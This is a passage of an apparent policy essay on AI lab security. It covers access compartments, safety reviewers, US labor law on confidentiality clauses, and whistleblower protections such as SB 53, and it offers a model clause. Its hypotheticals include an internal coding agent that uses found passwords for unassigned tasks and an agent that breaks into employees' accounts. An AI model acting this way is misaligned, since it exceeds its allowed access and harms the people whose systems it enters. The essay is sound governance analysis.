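Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, not with espionage or trade-secret theft, although headlines have called him an alleged spy. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). In a motion, the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrongly assuming the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

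A magistrate judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, but prosecutors asked the court on November 25 to revoke it, and a hearing was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Prosecutors now allege that investigators found dozens of recorded meetings, many of which may contain trade secrets, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

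If the allegations are true, the device bypassed every rule about who could open which file. Executives discuss information from many compartments in one room, so a microphone there could collect more than any single employee's user account would show.

OpenAI had earlier laid off some of its insider risk team, which guards against staff passing secrets to outsiders, according to a report that Zafar relayed in 2025 in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed that it had changed the team and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. The number of people who left isn't public, and the published accounts of the Alfozan case don't connect it to the layoffs.

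### What a smaller circle costs

These cases are a strong argument for giving fewer people access. Simple arithmetic can illustrate what the lab gives up by doing so. The figures are invented and assume that people act independently of one another.

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year and a 2% chance of noticing a hidden danger in the project. The chance that at least one of *n* people with access does something is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each person's chance of doing it.

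| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance that someone notices the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 150 | 14% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Cutting the access list from 1,000 people to 150 removes most of the risk of a leak and barely reduces the chance of detecting the danger. Cutting it again to 50 lowers the leak risk by only another nine percentage points, but leaves the lab with roughly a one-in-three chance of missing the danger.

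The lab can do better by adding people who are more likely to spot the problem. Suppose it keeps the group of 50 and adds five trained safety reviewers, each with a 20% chance of spotting it. The chance that someone notices rises from 64% to 88%, while the chance of a leak stays at about 5%. To get the same improvement from ordinary staff, the lab would need to add about 55 people, which would double the chance of a leak to 10%.

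Colleagues tend to miss the same things because they go to the same meetings and hear the same reassurances from the same manager. Since their judgments aren't independent, the chance that anyone notices a problem is lower than the table suggests, especially in a small team. Leaks also cluster, perhaps after a bitter round of layoffs.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who notices a problem speaks up. If each person who notices has only an even chance of telling anyone, the chance that someone on the 50-person team speaks up falls from 64% to 39%. Problems are therefore most likely to go unreported when a team is small and its members are afraid to speak.

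The table also doesn't compare the harms. Even 50 people may be far too many to have access to dangerous pathogen instructions, while 150 may be reasonable for a new training method whose theft would mostly cost the company money.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Manhattan Project, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium for the bomb. Most didn't know what they were making. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the bomb-design laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, described what followed in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*.

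The Army had told a few senior people at Oak Ridge what the plant was for, but not how the bomb worked. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers handling uranium in a way that would become deadly once the material was more enriched. The officers in charge knew roughly how much a bomb needed, and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that under some conditions a much smaller amount could start a reaction that would kill people nearby.

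Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had Segrè survey the whole plant while others worked out how to store the uranium safely. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. He expected the Army to object to his telling the staff why the rules mattered, but he thought the staff couldn't follow rules they didn't understand. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there were fully informed. This persuaded the Army to let him explain the rules, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

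Feynman told this story three decades later, so the details depend on his memory, but the organizational mistake is clear. By Groves's own rule, people who stored uranium needed to know how to store it safely. The officers' partial knowledge made things worse, because it gave them a plausible reason to think the plant was safe. The plant's staff didn't know enough to ask the right question, and the warning came from a visitor who happened to know both the physics and what the plant was doing.

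### Reviewers who can see across projects

A lab can appoint a small group of safety reviewers with a standing right to enter any compartment, so that finding dangers doesn't depend on luck. The reviewers need a complete list of projects, including those with code names. A reviewer who finds that one team's work endangers another must be able to warn the second team without the first team's permission. Reviewers shouldn't report to the heads of the projects they review, because they usually want to launch on time.

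Reviewers who can see across compartments would be prime targets for a spy, so the group should be small, its members' access should be logged, and they should read sensitive material on monitored machines that don't allow copying. They seldom need access to the model weights. The risk of spying doesn't justify doing without these reviewers, because someone in management already sees across the compartments and may have less time for review and more interest in a quick launch.

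The lab should also warn everyone exposed to a hazard, even when it must keep the cause secret. American workplace law takes this approach to chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Hazard Communication Standard lets a company withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but the company must still disclose the chemical's properties and effects. In a medical emergency, it must also tell the treating doctor the chemical's identity if the treatment requires it.

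That rule doesn't cover software, but a lab can copy the idea. Suppose a secret training method has made an internal coding agent prone to using any password it finds. The lab could send engineers elsewhere in the company a notice to keep the agent away from live systems because, in tests, it used passwords for tasks nobody had assigned. The notice wouldn't need to reveal anything about the training method.

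Feynman's worry applies here, because an instruction given without its reason may fail in a situation its author didn't foresee. An engineer who knows only about passwords might give the agent a stolen login cookie, which gives the same access. At least one person on each exposed team should therefore know the full reason for the instruction, or be able to reach a reviewer who does.

The clearest sign of failure is that reviewers first hear of a project when it's about to launch. By then any objection means a delay, and the people who made the risky choices have moved on to other work. A lab can check for this by comparing the date each project began with the date a reviewer first opened its files. It should also count how often project heads refuse reviewers access, and look for accidents in one compartment that staff in another had already learned how to prevent. If a lab has dozens of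 compartments and no warning has passed between them, it's more likely that nobody can see across them than that there was never anything to report.

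## Writing confidentiality rules that respect workers' right to act together

An AI lab has to tell its staff what they may say about their work. Most companies do this with a confidentiality clause in a contract or handbook, which their lawyers tend to write broadly to cover leaks nobody has foreseen. In the United States, an overly broad clause can break the law even if the company never punishes anyone for violating it.

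Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to form unions, to bargain collectively, and to engage in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection." Section 8(a)(1) prohibits employers from interfering with, restraining or coercing employees who exercise these rights. Neither section requires a union, so both apply to an AI lab whose staff have never considered forming one.

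### Who the Act covers

The Act covers most employees of private companies, including highly paid professionals. It excludes independent contractors, so a freelance biologist who tests models for a lab probably has no section 7 rights. It also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, fire, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who can effectively recommend such decisions, even if they have only one of these powers.

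Congress added this exclusion in 1947, shortly after the Supreme Court let foremen at the Packard Motor Car Company unionize. Legislators thought a company was entitled to the loyalty of the people who supervise its workers. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to managers in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), although the Act doesn't mention them. A manager in this sense is anyone who sets company policy or has real discretion in carrying it out, even if nobody reports to them.

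The head of testing who wrote the invented memo is probably a supervisor. Under the Board's 1982 decision in *Parker-Robb Chevrolet*, the lab can generally fire her for joining her team's complaint about understaffing without violating the Act, but it can't fire her for refusing to break labor law on its behalf. The testers who report to her are still protected.

Technical leads are harder to classify. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court treated a university's professors as managers because they effectively ran its academic affairs. But the Court noted that engineers who lead project teams usually count as employees, even though they plan the work and direct colleagues. A lead who only divides up coding tasks is therefore probably covered, but one who decides who works on what, and whose boss holds her responsible for the team's performance, may not be. A researcher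 on the committee that sets the company's risk limits could count as a manager. Awkwardly for labs, a safety researcher's claim to protection under this law weakens as her real power over launches grows.

Knowing an organization's secrets doesn't remove workers' right to act together. In labor law, a "confidential employee" is someone who assists managers with labor relations, so access to model weights doesn't by itself put a worker in that category.

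### Acting together

Kenneth Prill, a truck driver for Meyers Industries, complained several times about his truck's brakes. After an accident in Tennessee, he refused to drive it and contacted state officials, and the company fired him. The NLRB held in 1984, and again in 1986, that the National Labor Relations Act didn't protect him because he had acted alone. In 1986 it also said that one person's action can count as concerted if that person is trying to start or prepare for group action, or is bringing a group's complaint to management.

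A tester acts in concert when she messages her colleagues, "Are we all working double shifts? Should we say something?", even if nobody answers, but not when she asks her boss only for a lighter schedule of her own. Whether speaking up at a staff meeting counts depends on whether the speaker was raising a group concern, which the Board decides by considering all the circumstances under *Miller Plastic Products* (2023).

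An employee of Vermont Information Processing, a software company, made a spreadsheet where colleagues could share their salaries. Within 90 minutes of discovering it, management disabled his account, fired him and took the spreadsheet down. The NLRB (2026) reports that in May a federal appeals court upheld its finding that the firing was illegal. The company had also fired three colleagues who discussed the spreadsheet and other matters in online chats. The court rejected the Board's findings on those three because the Board had relied on talk about "workplace conditions" in general, which was not part of the original complaint. The court did not hold that such talk was unprotected.

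Whether the Act protects an action also depends on the action's purpose. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), employees of a Texas paper-products company wanted to hand out a union newsletter on their own time. Parts of it were political, including criticism of a president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The company objected that it had no control over the minimum wage and that its employees already earned more than that. The Supreme Court ruled for the employees, reading "mutual aid or protection" to include efforts to improve their lot as employees through outside channels, such as legislatures. But the Court also recognized that the connection to employees' interests could be too remote for the Act to apply, and it left the Board to work out where that happens.

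### Two tests for a workplace rule

Employers rarely write rules that openly ban talk about pay. The difficult cases involve rules whose general wording might cover it. The Board has used two tests for such rules since 2017.

The older one comes from *Boeing* (2017), which concerned a ban on unauthorized cameras at Boeing's sites. The Board weighed the rule's possible effect on section 7 rights against the company's reasons for it, and upheld the ban. It also sorted rules into categories, some of which were always lawful while others, such as bans on discussing wages, were not. Later decisions added rules against disparaging the company to the always-lawful category.

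The NLRB replaced this test in *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (2023), over one dissent. The majority thought that *Boeing* gave too much weight to employers' interests, and that sorting rules into categories by subject ignored how a company had drafted them. Under the new test, the general counsel, who prosecutes cases before the Board, must first show that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from exercising their rights. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job and is thinking of acting with colleagues. If that employee could reasonably read the rule as a threat, it is presumptively unlawful, even if a harmless reading is also reasonable. The employer's intent doesn't matter. The employer can rebut the presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule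 could not serve.

The majority interpreted ambiguous rules against the employer because workers who fear losing their jobs tend to avoid anything an unclear rule might forbid. Such a rule can therefore silence them even if no one enforces it.

Here is how two clauses would probably fare.

| Test | "Do not discuss internal matters." | "Do not disclose model weights, unpublished model designs, or technical details that would materially help someone cause serious harm." |
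|---|---|---|
| *Boeing* | Probably unlawful. It covers pay and staffing, and the need to protect secrets doesn't justify that. | Lawful. It hardly affects section 7 rights, and the lab has strong reasons for it. |
| *Stericycle* | Almost certainly unlawful. An employee could easily think it covers her salary, and a narrower clause would protect the secrets. | Probably lawful. If someone did find a reading that covers working conditions, the lab could show that it needs the clause. |

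The tests differ most on a clause between these two. Suppose a handbook bans discussion of "internal matters" in a paragraph that otherwise deals only with source code and customer data. Under *Boeing*, the Board might have read the phrase in context and accepted it, but under *Stericycle*, a cautious employee's broader reading could be enough for the Board to find it unlawful. Even under the narrow clause, a manager could stretch "technical details" to cover the number of vacancies on the safety team, so the lab should define the term or give examples.

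Trade secret law still protects the weights if a confidentiality clause is found unlawful, but discipline under that clause can be harder to defend. In *Continental Group* (2011), the Board held that punishing a worker under an overbroad rule is illegal if her conduct was protected, or was close enough to protected conduct to raise the same concerns. An employer can avoid liability by proving that it acted because the conduct disrupted work, rather than because it broke the rule. A lab that fires a tester for discussing shift lengths with a friend outside the company could lose on this ground, but it should not lose if it fires her for uploading weights.

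### Danger to the public

Many lab employees worry more about how a model could harm strangers than about their own working conditions. Two Board decisions suggest that section 7 gives them little help.

In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), two nursing-home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The Board ruled that the Act didn't protect the call because it was about the residents' welfare and not the employees' working conditions, though the heat presumably affected the employees too.

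In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers in Massachusetts wrote to a school committee that planned to give its bus contract to a different company, which then refused to hire drivers who had written letters. The Board protected the drivers whose letters raised shared concerns about their employment, such as their pay and union contract, but not those who wrote only about children's safety or the company's poor record. A federal appeals court enforced the decision in 2008.

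Suppose two testers decide together to tell a reporter about the invented memo.

The workers' claim to protection is strongest for part (e), that four of the safety team's nine posts are empty, because staffing determines how much work each person has. If they say they are checking twice as many transcripts as they can read properly, the Act very likely protects them, even if they add that the public is less safe as a result. In *Misericordia Hospital* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the Board's protection of a nurse who had helped prepare a critical report for hospital accreditors, with staffing among its major complaints. Patient care was hard to separate from nurses' workloads, just as the quality of safety testing is hard to separate from testers' workloads.

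Part (c), that the score exceeds the company's limit, describes a danger to outsiders. Under *Orchard Park*, the testers probably have no protection if that is all they say. They might be protected if they complained that the danger also affected them at work, for example because the model was an agent that had broken into employees' accounts during testing.

Part (d), the manager's decision to launch anyway, is closer to the line between protected and unprotected speech. "The company is reckless" resembles the unprotected letters in *Five Star*, but "Our manager told us to approve tests that we had failed, and threatened our bonuses if we refused" is a complaint about how the company treats its staff. The testers can only say this if it is true, and the memo doesn't record any such order or threat.

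*Eastex* concerns an engineer's interests as an employee. If a model could help someone kill a million people, she could be among them, but she shares that danger with people who have never set foot in the lab. A better argument for protection is that a safety tester's job is to prevent such harm, so being overruled or ignored is a condition of her work. That argument has some force, but if the Board accepted it in full, almost any professional could turn a disagreement about a product into a labor dispute, and *Orchard Park* would have little effect. The present Board is unlikely to go that far. For an employee whose concern is purely about the public, the whistleblower statutes are the better place to look for protection.

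The Act also doesn't let employees use every document they can find. They can generally discuss conditions they learn about through their work, but they can lose the Act's protection if they search through files they have no right to open. The testers can tell the reporter about the empty posts, but they would be wise not to hand over the memo.

### Disloyal speech

Employees acting together over working conditions can still lose protection by attacking the company's product. The leading case is *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), usually known as *Jefferson Standard* after the broadcaster. During a dispute over a new contract, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that mocked its programs and accused it of treating Charlotte as a second-class city. The leaflets didn't mention the labor dispute. The company fired the technicians responsible,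 and the Supreme Court upheld the firings as a response to disloyalty.

The Board now asks whether an appeal to outsiders makes clear its connection to a labor dispute, and whether it is so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue that it should lose protection. Employees can lose protection even when they state the connection. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minnesota wanted paid sick leave, and put up posters that were explicitly about sick leave and suggested that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. The Board ruled for the workers, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for the employer.

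This is difficult for lab employees because a complaint about safety staffing almost always implies that the product is less safe. Saying "four of our nine posts are empty, and tired reviewers miss things" ties the complaint to working conditions. Urging customers to cancel their subscriptions because the model is dangerous is much riskier, especially if the employees exaggerate their test results.

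### The law in December 2026

*Stericycle* still stands, but the Board may soon overturn it. The Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025. It regained a quorum in January 2026, and James Macy's arrival on August 17 gave Republicans a 3–1 majority, according to Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026). Republicans now have the three votes that the Board, by custom, requires to overturn a precedent.

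Nine days later, the Board's general counsel published *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026), which names 13 issues and 15 precedents she wants the Board to reconsider. She had already taken a position in a case on seven of the issues and planned to challenge the precedents on the other six when she got the chance.

| Issue | Decision | Carey's position in August 2026 |
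|---|---|---|
| Severance and other employment agreements | *McLaren Macomb* (2023) | Already argued |
| Consent orders, which settle a case on the employer's terms | *Metro Health* (2024) | Already argued |
| Work rules | *Stericycle* (2023) | Already argued |
| Mandatory meetings about unions | *Amazon.com Services* (2024) | Already argued |
| Employers' predictions about unionization | *Siren Retail* (2024) | Already argued |
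| Dress codes | *Tesla* (2022) | Already argued |
| Waiver of the right to bargain | *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024) | Already argued |
| Orders to bargain with a union | *Cemex* (2023) | Planned |
| Changing conditions before bargaining | *Wendt* and *Tecnocap* (2023) | Planned |
| Fees paid by workers who object to union membership | *Kroger* (2014) | Planned |
| Protected concerted activity | *Miller Plastic* and *Lion Elastomers II* (2023) | Planned |
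| Collecting union dues after a contract expires | *Valley Hospital* (2022) | Planned |
| Broader compensation for workers | *Thryv* (2022) | Planned |

Carey is asking the Board to overrule *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell International. Overruling *Miller Plastic* could also affect lab employees by narrowing the definition of concerted activity, which would make it riskier to be the only person who speaks up at a meeting. *McLaren Macomb* mainly affects departing employees.

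Carey's memo doesn't change the law. She told the NLRB's regional offices to keep investigating cases and, where justified, prosecuting them under existing precedent. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, likewise warns its clients that a precedent remains binding until the Board changes it.

The Board's new majority reversed its first precedent on September 23, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The case, *Lion Elastomers*, concerned what an employer may do when someone is abusive during otherwise protected activity. The Board's 2023 decision had given employees extra leeway in some settings. Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* explains that the Board has returned to its 2020 *General Motors* decision, which lets an employer punish abuse if it would have punished the same behavior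 in any other context. A lab can therefore fire a tester who threatens her manager while complaining about shifts, but only if it would also fire an engineer who made a similar threat over a parking space.

The Board made this reversal mostly on procedural grounds, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*, so it may not show how the Board would treat *Stericycle*. An appeals court had already vacated the 2023 decision, and the Board concluded that the decision had not survived. That reasoning could threaten other precedents that courts have thrown out. Carey's memo cites court rulings against *Miller Plastic* and *Thryv* but none against *Stericycle*, so the Board would probably have to reject *Stericycle* on its merits.

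In October the Board upheld a Tesla rule restricting the use of company technology at a New York plant where employees were organizing. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports that the Board applied a 2019 precedent, so the decision doesn't settle *Stericycle*'s future either.

### Weak enforcement and the employers' complaint

Employees can't sue under section 8(a)(1) themselves. They have six months to file a charge with the NLRB, and only the general counsel can decide to prosecute it. Their rights therefore depend heavily on the agency's staff and priorities.

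The agency is short of staff. According to Faegre Drinker, another law firm, someone who files a charge must now submit initial evidence, including a timeline and a list of witnesses, within two weeks, and the case then waits until an investigator is available. In October the agency closed its Memphis office to save money, according to Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office*. Carey has also told regional offices to be more selective about work-rule cases, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

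Carey would say the agency is recovering. In her August memo, she reports that staff had finished investigating 9,247 of the cases pending on January 7, cutting the number awaiting a decision in regional offices by more than half. This is an improvement for people who had been waiting, but the figures don't show how many of them won, or whether employees with a complaint about a confidentiality clause still think it worth filing.

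A lab would be shortsighted to keep a broad clause because nobody seems likely to challenge it now. The Board treats keeping an unlawful rule in force as a violation in itself, so an employee can challenge a clause years after the company wrote it, and a future NLRB general counsel may be more eager to prosecute.

Employers' serious complaint about *Stericycle* is that they can't tell in advance whether a rule is legal. McDermott Will & Emery's *NLRB Decision Undercuts Work Rules and Policies* points out that it wouldn't help a company if its employees testified en masse that they had never read a rule as a threat. The firm says the test "merely tests the imagination of the NLRB and its counsel." One lawyer who spoke to SHRM said there were effectively no safe harbors, and another thought employers would find it extremely difficult to prove that no narrower rule would work.

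*Boeing*'s categories did offer more certainty. A lab has good reason to want certainty, since it may need to fire someone quickly for a dangerous leak and be confident that the firing will survive a legal challenge. It also can't list every hazard in advance, because next year's model may produce dangerous information of a kind nobody has foreseen.

But this complaint is weaker for an AI lab than for most employers, because weights, source code and pathogen transcripts are easy to name, while a rule requiring staff to be "respectful" is hard to write precisely. The lab can cover unforeseen hazards by describing the harm and having a reviewer mark the documents. It would want a precise clause even if *Stericycle* no longer applied, because an engineer who has to guess what "internal matters" means may guess wrong about something dangerous.

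### California's separate protection

Several of the leading labs are based in California, where employees have rights that don't depend on the NLRB. Section 232 of the state's Labor Code prohibits employers from requiring employees to keep their wages secret, making them sign away the right to disclose their wages, or punishing them for doing so. Section 232.5 applies the same rules to information about working conditions.

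The California sections don't require concerted activity, so they can protect a tester who complains on her own. They also don't exclude supervisors. In *Grant-Burton v. Covenant Care* (2002), a state appeals court let a marketing director sue over being fired after discussing bonuses with colleagues. An employee can take a claim to state officials or to court without waiting for an NLRB investigator. A company might argue that federal labor law displaces the state claim if the same conduct was concerted, but it would struggle to make that argument about a supervisor, whom the federal Act excludes.

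Section 232.5 doesn't let employees disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information. It would therefore protect the head of testing if she told a friend that four of her team's nine posts were empty, but not if she sent the friend a transcript. Whether parts (c) and (d) of the memo count as "working conditions" is uncertain, for much the same reasons as under federal law. The company could also argue that an unpublished score is proprietary.

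### A model clause

The following clause aims to satisfy *Stericycle* and the California sections while protecting what a lab most needs to keep secret.

> You must not give any of the following to anyone the company has not authorized to receive it:
>
> 1. model weights;
> 2. source code, or training methods, model designs and test scores that the company has not published;
> 3. instructions, test transcripts or attack code that would materially help someone cause serious harm, if a reviewer has marked them hazardous or has not yet reviewed them;
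> 4. passwords, or rotas that show when nobody is guarding a system.
>
> You may discuss pay, hours, workload, staffing levels, discipline, workplace safety and how managers treat staff. You may do this without permission, alone or with others, and you may talk to co-workers, a union, a government agency or a journalist. You may criticize the company. If your complaint involves something on the list, you may still make it, but you must leave that item out.
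>
> A separate policy explains how to report a danger or a suspected violation of law, and when you may include listed items in a report.

The list comes first so that people know what they must protect. The third item relies on the lab's marking procedure, so the deadline for reviewing new transcripts applies to it as well. The fourth item is the most likely to cause trouble because rotas are also working conditions. An employee can still complain that she works every weekend.

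The clause bars a tester from sending a reporter parts (a), (b) or (c) of the memo. Part (c) is covered because it reveals something about an unpublished score. The clause expressly allows her to discuss (e). Part (d), which says that a manager overruled the safety team, isn't on the clause's list, so she can't violate the clause by disclosing it, but the Act might not protect her if the lab punished her for doing so. A lab that wants to hear about such decisions should promise not to punish workers for disclosing them.

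Some companies would rather keep the broad clause and add a sentence such as "Nothing in this policy limits your rights under the National Labor Relations Act." But few engineers know what those rights are. An employee who reads "do not discuss internal matters" followed by that sentence still can't tell whether she may mention her salary, so the safe choice is to say nothing. The Board observed in *Ingram Book* (1994) that ordinary employees "do not generally carry lawbooks to work." The general sentence is also weak under *Stericycle*, because a company that could have written a narrower rule can't easily prove that it needed the broad one. One lawyer who spoke to SHRM warned that "even policies laden with disclaimers might not suffice."

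A disclaimer is more useful if it is specific. In *First Transit* (2014), the Board said that a disclaimer might save an unclear rule if it described employees' rights broadly enough and appeared prominently, near the rule it qualified. The second paragraph of the model clause does this by naming the subjects employees can discuss and the people they can talk to. It would not fix a first paragraph that banned discussion of "internal matters," because the two paragraphs would contradict each other, and an employee worried about her job would probably obey the stricter one.

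## Protecting safety reports made outside the company

Labor law does little to protect a tester whose only worry is that a model could kill members of the public. Most whistleblower laws have the same gap, because legislators usually write them for people who report lawbreaking, and a lab can build something very dangerous without breaking any law.

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, often after a disaster. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

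Federal employees have stronger protection because the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets them report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a rule. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. Her agency fired her. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Act protected her warning. In an earlier ruling in the same case, it had told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The standard isn't especially demanding, since a shortage of two patrol officers was enough to meet it.

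### California's SB 53

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, applies a version of this standard to AI companies. It protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe their information shows either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules.

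The definition of catastrophic risk makes the first kind of report much narrower than the federal standard. The definition covers only foreseeable and material risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that contributed to 200 deaths in 200 separate conversations would probably not qualify, because each death would be a separate incident.

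The second kind of report has no casualty threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that violates its framework also violates the law. This will be the easier claim for many safety staff, because an employee who can't prove that a model might kill more than 50 people may still be able to show that her employer launched it in breach of its own published limit.

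The head of testing in the invented memo and her testers count as covered employees because their job includes assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor doesn't count, and neither does an engineer on an unrelated product who happens to find the same transcript.

SB 53 protects reports made outside the company only if they go to the California Attorney General or a federal authority. The state's Office of Emergency Services is not among these recipients, although SB 53 requires it to collect incident reports from developers and the public. A tester who reports a danger to that office rather than to the Attorney General has a weaker claim to protection if the danger breaks no law. She can avoid this by using the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 opens to covered employees.

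If a company punishes an employee for a report protected by SB 53, she can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This burden matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI attributed the firing to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said it had nothing to do with her concerns. An outsider can't tell who is right. SB 53's burden of proof would help someone in that position only if her concerns met the law's threshold, and child-safety concerns often won't.

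A judge can grant temporary relief, such as an order keeping the employee in her job, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company violated the law. The judge must consider whether the firing would make her colleagues afraid to speak up. The order stays in force during an appeal. The court can also award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. But SB 53 sets no fine for retaliation, because its penalties cover only what developers publish and report and whether they follow their frameworks.

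Two exclusions in SB 53 could matter to labs that work for the federal government. The law doesn't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A tester on a military project should therefore check what the contract requires before she relies on state law.

### Reports of lawbreaking, and New York's broader rule

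California employees outside the risk teams can rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, or to people inside the company who can act, if the employee reasonably believes that someone has violated a law or regulation. SB 53 confirms that they can use the section to report violations of SB 53. They don't have to prove that anyone was in danger. Since 2024, the law has presumed that an employer who punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report is retaliating, unless the employer can show otherwise.

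Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI lab could therefore argue that it fired a tester for handing over an unpublished training method, not for reporting a violation. SB 53's employee protections contain no such exception. An engineer who relies on 1102.5 alone is safer if she reports what happened and leaves out the technical material.

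New York also protects reports of dangers that break no law. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has no threshold of 50 people. Recipients include Congress, the state legislature, courts, regulators and the police. The employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, she reasonably fears that her supervisor would destroy evidence, or if the danger is imminent and serious. A court can order reinstatement and back pay, and can add punitive damages for willful or malicious retaliation.

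Most states protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception. New Jersey comes close because its law also protects employees who object to practices that conflict with a clear public policy on health or safety. Two testers who see the same transcript can have quite different rights depending on whether they work in San Francisco or Manhattan.

### Federal limits on secrecy contracts

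A right to report gives an employee little protection if the company can sue her for revealing its secrets. The trade secret immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) reduces this risk under both federal and state trade secret law, in criminal as well as civil cases. It covers confidential disclosures to officials and attorneys, and documents filed in court under seal, which the public can't read. Someone who sues over retaliation can also give the secrets to her lawyer and use them in the case, as long as she files any documents containing them under seal and doesn't otherwise disclose them without a court order.

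The immunity may not protect a tester from being sued. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had been filmed carrying boxes of documents out of the office. He replied that he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. The judge refused to dismiss the case because it had not yet been established what the documents were or whether he would use them only for that purpose. The judge also ordered him to return them. A tester is in a better position if she takes one relevant page than if she takes everything.

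The employer's duty to give notice of the immunity applies to contracts signed or updated since May 11, 2016, including those with contractors and consultants. The immunity's main weakness is that it doesn't cover someone who reveals a trade secret to warn of a danger that breaks no law. This gives employees another reason to check whether the company has broken its published framework, because the immunity can apply to reports of a suspected breach.

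The second rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Its Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalize a company for a contract's wording even if nobody has enforced it. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations agree not to discuss the investigations without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the agreement had silenced. The rule also covers companies that don't sell shares to the public. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up SEC whistleblower awards.

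In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged the agreements required employees to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. They also said the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

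The SEC appears never to have announced a charge or penalty over the complaint. That doesn't show the agreements were lawful, since the SEC investigates in private and often closes cases without comment. The allegations were at least plausible, because KBR's requirement of permission from the legal department was a milder version of the same restriction. But even a contract that fully complied with Rule 21F-17 would only leave an employee free to talk to the SEC about securities law. That could include a misleading safety claim to investors, but not a dangerous model that the company has described honestly.

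### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with five co-sponsors from both parties. The sponsors thought severance and non-disclosure agreements were discouraging AI employees from going to the government, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the Office of Sen. Chris Coons.

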